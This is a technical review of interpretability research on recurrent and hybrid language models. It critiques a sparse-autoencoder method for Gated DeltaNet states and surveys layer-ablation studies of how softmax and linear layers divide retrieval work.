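Ordinary sparse autoencoders learn directions for vectors, but a recurrent layer's memory is a matrix, and each token changes it by an outer product. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, a single-author preprint, describes a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary entries, or atoms, have that same shape. An atom is $v_i w_i^\top$, where $v_i$ takes the place of a value and $w_i$ the place of a key. For a state of 128 by 128 numbers it needs 256 parameters, while an unrestricted atom needs 16,384. (Young writes the model's own update with the key first but uses the atom's second vector as the key, so anyone implementing the method should check the order.)

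The main experiments use the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Young trained autoencoders on the states from 5,000 web passages, allowing 32 of 2,048 atoms to be active at a time. At the main site, head 4 of layer 9, only 316 atoms were ever active on held-out text. Young divides them into 222 "registers", which resemble the model's writes at the positions where they fire, and 94 "bundles", which don't. Even the registers have a median cosine of only 0.26 with those writes. Some registers have recognisable triggers, such as one that fires at delimiters next to list numerals and another that fires on pieces of newly introduced names.

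The autoencoder's atoms learn to reconstruct the state, which contains the writes of many tokens, but Young tests whether one atom can replace the write of a single token. At a position where the autoencoder is active, Young replaces the model's write with the strongest atom, scaled by its coefficient from the autoencoder, and runs the rest of the model. For comparison, Young either deletes the write or replaces it with a random atom scaled by the same coefficient. The score is the KL divergence between the changed and original next-token distributions.

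| Layer (head 4) | Positions | Atom | Write deleted | Random atom | Atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The atom gave a closer distribution than deletion at 92.4% of all 4,851 positions. The average over the 15 active heads of layer 9 was 89.3%, so the result does not depend on the choice of the main head. The random atoms did worse than deletion, so the direction of the atom matters.

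However, doing better than deletion is only weak evidence that the atom captures what the token wrote. The improvement is small in layers 1 and 17, where the median divergence with the atom is still over 70% of the divergence caused by deletion. If most writes at a head share a component, inserting that component would also do better than deletion at most positions, without capturing anything specific to the token. Comparing the atom with the head's average write, or with another token's write, would be more informative.

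An ordinary autoencoder trained on the flattened state did just as well at the main site when Young used singular value decomposition to reduce its reconstruction to the closest single outer product. This replacement beat deletion at 91.36% of positions, compared with 91.25% for the atoms built as outer products. Young attributes the similar results to forgetting, which leaves the state dominated by one outer product that both methods find. The experiment therefore supports using an outer product as the replacement, but doesn't show that the dictionary's atoms must have that shape.

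The effect sizes are also hard to reconcile. The preprint reports that deleting a register's write changes the model's top prediction at a median of 70% of its firings, yet deleting every register's write across 20 passages raised the loss by only 0.005 bits per token. It also reports median divergences of 0.0004 to 0.0007 for single registers, roughly a thousandth of the value in the table, and doesn't explain the gap.

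### Predicting the effect on a logit

Young also derives a formula for how an added atom changes the logit of a particular token:

$$\Delta \ell \approx G\; (w_i^\top q_t)\; (v_i^\top e)$$

Here $G$ is the product of the forget gates between the write and the read, and $e$ is the token's output embedding. The derivation compares a run that contains the extra atom with one that doesn't. All later writes are the same in both runs, so they cancel, and the difference between the two states changes only as the gates shrink it and later erasures remove components from it. Reading the state with the query returns $v_i$ scaled by the query's match with $w_i$, and $v_i$ then raises the logit in proportion to its match with $e$. For example, with gates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, a query match of 0.5 and an embedding match of 2, the logit rises by about 0.65.

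The formula leaves out erasure because $w_i$ is assumed to be nearly orthogonal to most later keys. When this assumption fails, the error can be large. In the earlier three-token example, the first key is orthogonal to the query, so the formula would give an effect of zero, but the exact weight is $-0.48$. This approximation is unnecessary, because carrying the query backwards through the text gives the exact weight within the layer. The formula also compares $v_i$ directly with the output embedding, as if the output projection and all later layers only rescaled $v_i$, and this approximation is harder to avoid.

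Across seven registers and one bundle, the formula reached a median $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. According to the main text, this involved no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, $G$ was fitted by least squares, with one number for each combination of prompt, atom and token. With so many fitted numbers, a high $R^2$ shows little more than that the effect grows in proportion to the size of the added atom. The formula also fits only the model's leading candidates, and $R^2$ drops to about 0.05 at rank 50. Better evidence is that the logit change never had the opposite sign to the query match in 10,000 trials.

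Young's test of single writes gave weaker results. For each target token, the formula supplied a direction that should raise the token's logit. The change had the predicted sign in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between predicted and measured sizes was only 0.16. The pooled $R^2$ was −0.06, slightly worse than predicting the average change every time. The formula seems useful for choosing the direction of an edit, but not for estimating how much the logit will change.

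### Editing what the model writes next

Young tried to change the model's text by writing the chosen direction at three consecutive positions, with three times the strength of a normal write. Target tokens that the model had initially ranked between 100 and 1,000 then appeared in all the 20-token continuations, up from 33.3%. Targets in the other three groups, most of which started far lower in the ranking, never appeared.

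The successful group had 300 trials, but they came from 30 prompts and apparently only two target tokens. The published success rates are 33.3%, 66.7% and 100%, all multiples of one third, which suggests that many trials were nearly identical. Young describes this as the first known steering of the cache in a state-space or hybrid recurrent layer. Paulo and colleagues had already steered Mamba's state in 2024, although they used an average difference between states instead of a write aimed at a particular token.

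Young amplified atoms in Qwen3.5-4B that are more active at sentence boundaries. Amplifying them to five times their normal boundary activation reduced the number of line breaks in 400 tokens from 16.8 to 11.2, while amplifying random atoms at ten times raised it to 19.0. Young chose the fivefold strength after seeing the results, but the effect remained statistically significant after correction for the four strengths tried. An attempt to change the rate of capitalised words by intervening in another layer had no effect.

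### Resembling a write and replacing it

The replacement test had very different results at other sites. The table compares them with how closely the registers at each site resemble the model's own writes:

| Model and site | Median cosine with the writes | Atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 0.26 | 91.2% |
| Gated DeltaNet, Qwen3.5-4B, layer 12 | 0.15 | 48% |
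| DeltaNet, 1.3B, layer 12 | 0.997 | 48.3% |
| Mamba-2, 370M, layer 24 | 0.06 | 88.1% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5B, layer 12 | 0.18 | 45.3% |

Similarity to the missing write isn't the main reason an atom works better than deletion. If it were, DeltaNet should have the best result and Mamba-2 the worst, but nearly the opposite is true. Within the main head, bundles also beat deletion almost as often as registers do, 89.0% of the time against 91.4%. Young's explanation for DeltaNet is that, without a forget gate, the state reflects its whole history and the latest write has little influence on it.

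The failure in the 4-billion-parameter model matters most for practical use because it involves the same type of layer and the same training recipe. The logit formula also fails there, with an $R^2$ of −0.05. Young argues that insufficient training isn't the cause because this autoencoder had a lower reconstruction error than the one for the smaller model. But that error is a raw squared difference, so it also depends on how large the states are. Some summary statements in the preprint don't reflect these results. One appendix says that atoms beat deletion more than 89% of the time throughout the Qwen range, and the conclusion counts RWKV-7 among the successes.

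The atoms also vary between training runs. When Young retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, fewer than 1% of atoms recurred with a cosine above 0.9, although the numbers of registers and bundles stayed similar. A label such as "delimiter atom" therefore describes one training run. Before using it to explain the model, researchers should check that other runs find an atom with the same triggers and effects.

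### The shape of Mamba-2's write

Young attributes the differences in cosine between architectures to the shape of their writes, and describes Mamba-2's write as diagonal. That description appears to be wrong. A table of recurrences in *OSDN* (2026), which proposes another delta-rule layer, gives Mamba-2 the plain forget-gate rule, $S_t = g_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$, and *FG²-GDN* lists the same rule in transposed form. The write in this rule is an outer product, as in Gated DeltaNet. Young's appendix also treats the Mamba-2 state as a 128-by-64 matrix, which fits an outer product better than a diagonal.

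The shape of the write therefore can't explain why Mamba-2's atoms have a lower cosine than Gated DeltaNet's. On Mamba-2, the logit formula had an $R^2$ of −0.07, and the edits that changed Qwen's text had no effect in 3,600 trials. Yet the formula should carry over more easily to Mamba-2 than to Gated DeltaNet, at least within the layer, because Mamba-2 has no erasure to ignore. Either the later layers distort the signal more, or the mismatched atoms cause the failure. Repeating the experiment with outer-product atoms would help distinguish these explanations.

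## Models that combine softmax and linear layers

Qwen3.5, whose Gated DeltaNet states Young tried to edit, also has softmax layers, which produce attention maps directly. Reading these maps as if the model were an ordinary transformer can mislead, because earlier linear layers may have moved information from other tokens into a position before a softmax layer attends to it.

Suppose a linear layer adds 0.9 times token 1's vector to position 2, and the softmax layer above it gives position 1 a weight of 0.2 and position 2 a weight of 0.8. If we ignore everything else in the two layers, the output contains 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92 of token 1 and 0.8 of token 2, even though token 2 has four times the weight of token 1 in the softmax map. Linear layers can also determine where the softmax layer attends, but the softmax map doesn't show that influence.

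### Removing one type of layer

*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) makes the clearest claim about what each type of layer does in a hybrid model. Michalak and Abreu hid a sentence about San Francisco in up to 4,096 tokens of essays and asked the model to find it. Setting the output of every attention head to zero reduced retrieval to 0% in RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. Giving the model the context and question twice, which is meant to help recurrent models, did not restore retrieval.

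They then kept only the heads with the most concentrated attention weights. With 5 of the 32 heads in each attention layer, about 15%, Jamba still retrieved almost perfectly and preserved 84% of its performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. These figures conflict with others in the paper. One passage reports that Jamba's retrieval collapses at six heads, which doesn't fit near-perfect retrieval with five. The paper also reports that the reduced model scored six points below the full one on MMLU, and the model without attention about 42 points below. A six-point loss is 16% of the full model's score only if that score was about 38, which is too low for a 42-point drop. If removing attention left Jamba guessing, at 25%, the full model scored about 67 and the reduced model kept roughly 91% of that.

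Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval "depends exclusively on self-attention layers". Their result supports the weaker claim that attention is necessary for retrieval. In another experiment, they switched attention off while RecurrentGemma-2B processed the prompt and back on while it generated the answer. Retrieval rose from 50.3% to 68.8%, so the recurrent layers had supplied whatever mixing of tokens the stored keys and values needed.

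In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed the softmax and linear components in turn from two models and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Qwen3.5-0.8B alternates the two layer types, while every block of Falcon-H1-0.5B runs Mamba-2 and attention in parallel.

| Model | Removed | MMLU | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
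|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Nothing | 48.9% | 51.6% | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 18 linear layers | 25.0% | 26.8% | 268,337 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 6 softmax layers | 21.4% | 34.1% | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Nothing | 56.8% | 51.2% | 5.6 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | All Mamba-2 paths | 22.4% | 26.5% | 295 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | All attention paths | 22.8% | 36.9% | 17.7 |

They conclude that both models use both components, and that next-token prediction depends more on the linear or state-space component. The MMLU scores can't be used to rank the components, because every ablated model scores close to chance.

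For Qwen, the perplexity comparison is uneven because it removes 18 linear layers but only six softmax layers, and skipping a layer also removes its feed-forward network. Borobia and colleagues therefore removed random layers as a control. Removing six at random gave an average perplexity of 41,154 over five trials, but nearly all of that average came from one trial that included the first layer. The other four trials averaged 350, lower than the 625 from removing the six softmax layers, so the control doesn't show that the softmax layers are unusually expendable.

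The Falcon result is better evidence because the model has equal numbers of Mamba-2 and attention paths, and the ablation leaves its feed-forward networks intact. Removing the Mamba-2 paths still multiplied perplexity by 53, while removing the attention paths multiplied it by 3.2.

### Gather and aggregate heads

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, explain how retrieval can depend on a few heads. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, one head, which they call a gather head, combines information from the words of each option at the line break that ends it. In a later layer, an aggregate head attends from the final position to these line breaks and selects the one for the correct option. Disabling either head in a pruned Llama-3.1-8B lowered MMLU accuracy from 66% to about 25%.

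Bick and colleagues found the same two steps in pure state-space models, though with smoother weights and spread across more heads. Arora and colleagues had seen Mamba complete a recall task within one layer. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to that study's use of shallow models and synthetic tasks.

So a large weight on a line break in an attention map has little to do with the line break. In a hybrid, a linear layer could do the gathering and a softmax layer the aggregating, and the softmax map would then show only the aggregation. Bick and colleagues tested aggregation in Zamba2-7B by zeroing only the last row of the attention matrix in nine heads, so the heads could still mix tokens at earlier positions. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on knowledge tasks stayed at 70%. Aggregation in this model therefore depends on attention, but the experiment doesn't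 show which layers gather.

The same researchers later built hybrids around the idea in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026). They ranked the 512 heads of Llama-3.2-1B by how much removing each one hurt performance on a dictionary lookup task, kept the top heads, and trained state-space heads to replace the others. The resulting model looked up 13.2% of the values correctly with no attention heads and 99% with ten.

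In the version with 20 attention heads and 492 state-space heads, a head counted as critical if removing it alone lowered lookup accuracy below 70%. Eleven of the 20 attention heads (55%) were critical, compared with five of the 492 state-space heads (1%). Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because the 20 attention heads had been chosen for their importance to the same task.

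Removing heads one at a time also misses what many heads do together. When Bick and colleagues trained versions with the same 20 attention heads but smaller recurrent states, lookup accuracy fell from 99.3% with 64 state dimensions to 72.6% with four. They acknowledge that retrieval isn't fully separate from the recurrent part, and they tested only models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

### Why the results differ

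Much of the disagreement disappears once a single model faces both kinds of task. Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, ablated each layer type in Qwen3.5 and measured the increase in negative log-likelihood, the model's loss on the correct text:

| Ablated | Retrieval questions | Text from books |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Recurrent layers | 1.5 | 3.7 |

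Michalak and Abreu's claim that retrieval fails without attention is compatible with Borobia and colleagues' claim that removing the linear layers harms ordinary prediction more than removing attention does.

The severity of the ablation matters too. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one value. They then altered the first three layers of the model, all of them linear, in several ways:

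| First three layers | Lookup accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.00 | 10.6 |
| Replaced by a linear map of each token separately | 1.00 | 44.7 |
| Token mixing set to zero, feed-forward networks kept | 0.00 | 1,059 |
| Removed | 0.00 | about 60,000 |

The replacement moves no information between tokens, yet it restores lookup completely and repairs most of the damage to perplexity. Most of the harm from removing the three linear layers must therefore come from giving later layers vectors in a form they can't use. Michalak and Abreu's reasoning would instead imply that retrieval also depends exclusively on these three layers. The same problem could explain much of the very high perplexity in the Borobia study, since removing all linear layers always removes the first one, although that study used a smaller model.

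Milder interventions leave every layer running and cut only one route from the context to the question. In Qwen3.5-4B, Lee and colleagues either reset the recurrent state at the boundary between the context and the question or masked attention across it. Accuracy on long-document questions was 30.2% with both routes open, 20.2% with attention alone and 5.1% with the recurrent state alone. Attention alone preserved 63% of the accuracy on questions whose answer appears word for word in the document, but 46% on the others. Fine-tuning on such questions raised the attention-only score to 25.0% and left the recurrent-only score almost unchanged at 5.0%, so measurements of each route's contribution in a base model may not hold after further training.

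Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, went further and mixed two contexts, each with its own dictionary and its own instruction about which language to answer in. They combined the stored attention keys and values (the attention cache) from one context with the recurrent state from the other. In at least 99% of cases, both Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B gave the value from the first context in the language specified in the second. Both the attention cache and the recurrent state come from normal runs, so the damage caused by removing a component is less of a concern.

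With the recurrent state discarded instead, the models could still name the language they were supposed to use, but answered in English. A softmax map with a strong weight on "French" therefore wouldn't establish why a model replies in French. Attention also doesn't account for everything in the stored keys and values, since linear layers lower in the network helped to compute them.

The ratio of layer types affects how much damage an ablation does, but it doesn't seem to determine where retrieval happens. Retrieval depends on softmax attention in Falcon-H1, which has one attention path for every Mamba-2 path, in Qwen3.5, where one layer in four uses softmax, and in Jamba, where one in eight does. But these models differ in many other ways, and none of these ablation studies varied the ratio alone.

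### Linear layers that write the query

In the dictionary task, one softmax layer in Qwen3.5-9B, called the reader, attends to the requested entry. When Zeng and colleagues removed token mixing from the three linear layers just before it, the reader's attention on the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. The model still answered every question correctly because later softmax layers made up for the loss. The same removal lowered accuracy to 0.13 in the 0.8-billion-parameter model, which has less redundancy.

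They then left everything in place and replaced the output of those three layers at the final position with their output from a prompt that asked about a different key. In 99% of cases the model answered the other question, although its prompt had not changed. The reader's attention also moved to the other entry. Recomputing the attention scores showed that the linear layers act mainly through the reader's query and hardly affect the keys. Copying only the linear layers' recurrent state just before the last token worked equally well.

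So the softmax map correctly shows where the value came from, but the linear layers selected the entry, and a removal test scored by accuracy would have made them look unimportant. This doesn't seem specific to Gated DeltaNet. Zeng and colleagues put the corresponding block of Qwen3.5-0.8B into Granite-4.0-1B, a Mamba-2 hybrid, using fitted linear maps to connect the two. Lookup accuracy was 0.92, compared with 0.01 without the block.

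Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, found a similar pattern with two-step questions. To say where the ball is, a model has to combine "the ball belongs to Alice" with "Alice is in the garden". They moved the final token's vector from one story into another and checked which place the model then named. Recurrent layers carried the key, "Alice", forward, and attention then used it to find the garden. In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of the step from key to answer on one task, although only 4 of the 28 token-mixing layers use attention.

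Some retrieval nevertheless took place after the last attention layer. Writing a different fact into the memory of the later recurrent layers multiplied the odds of the answer matching that fact by 1.3 to 2.7 in some hybrids, but three of the seven tested showed no such effect. Softmax maps could not reveal this step. This result also counts against Afendulev and colleagues' view that the model cannot look things up in its recurrent state.

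Few comparable tests have been run on large hybrids. The largest models in which Zeng and colleagues studied the linear layers are Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses 3 billion of its parameters per token. In both, several blocks write queries together. Transplanting those blocks together redirected 98% of answers in the first model and 75% in the second. Removing them left accuracy at 1.00 in the first and 0.34 in the second. Jamba-Mini is larger, with 51 billion parameters, but Michalak and Abreu removed only its attention. The studies that ablated both layer types in turn used models with at most about 4 billion parameters, and none of this work covers Kimi Linear or MiniMax-01. It is still unknown whether such models divide the work among their layers in the same way, particularly over long documents.

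### A procedure for mixed maps

A useful first step is to list the type of every layer in order, using the model's configuration. The linear layers just before each softmax layer are worth examining because they may write its query, and any linear layers after the last softmax layer because they may retrieve information on their own. It also matters whether the model was converted from a transformer, because a converted model may bypass its linear part, and a map of a bypassed layer can be exact without explaining any of the model's output. Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, found that existing conversions to hybrids relied almost entirely on softmax attention over a short window and bypassed the linear part.

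The next step is to ablate each layer type and measure both perplexity and the behaviour of interest. It's best to keep the feed-forward networks, handle the first layer separately, and compare the results with ablating random sets of the same number of layers. Resetting the state or masking attention at one boundary is less disruptive than zeroing whole layers. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) uses another option for softmax layers, setting the query and key weights to zero. This makes all scores equal, so the layer passes on a plain average of the earlier values.

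Softmax weights and implicit weights aren't on the same scale, so the maps for both types of layer should show the length of each token's contribution after the gate and output projection. To compare layers, it helps to divide that length by the length of the residual vector the contribution is added to, because the next layer normalises that vector before using it. If an early linear layer adds a vector of length 2 to a residual of length 4, and a late softmax layer adds one of length 5 to a residual of length 50, the relative sizes are 0.5 and 0.1. Size is only a rough guide to importance. Borobia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between how much a Qwen layer changed the residual vector and how much accuracy fell when that layer was removed. In Falcon, the correlation was only 0.27.

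Multiplying matrices of lengths to combine the maps across layers would bring back the problems of rollout, because lengths have no sign. A single backward pass avoids this if it freezes both the softmax weights, as CP-LRP does, and the coefficients of the recurrence, as MambaLRP does. Each method was tested on only one type of layer, so the combination needs its own test.

Freezing the softmax weights in a hybrid can make the combined map miss tokens that affect the answer. In the dictionary task, the map would trace "wood" back to its entry but could give almost no credit to the word "mango" in the question, although changing that word changes the answer. The final test should therefore include two interventions. One removes the tokens that the map ranks highest and compares the effect with removing random ones. The other transplants the linear layers' output at the final position from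 a prompt with a different question, and checks whether the answer and the softmax map both change to match that question. The transplant has to cover whole blocks of linear layers, because in Qwen3.5-9B, transplanting any one of the three layers before the reader never changed the answer.
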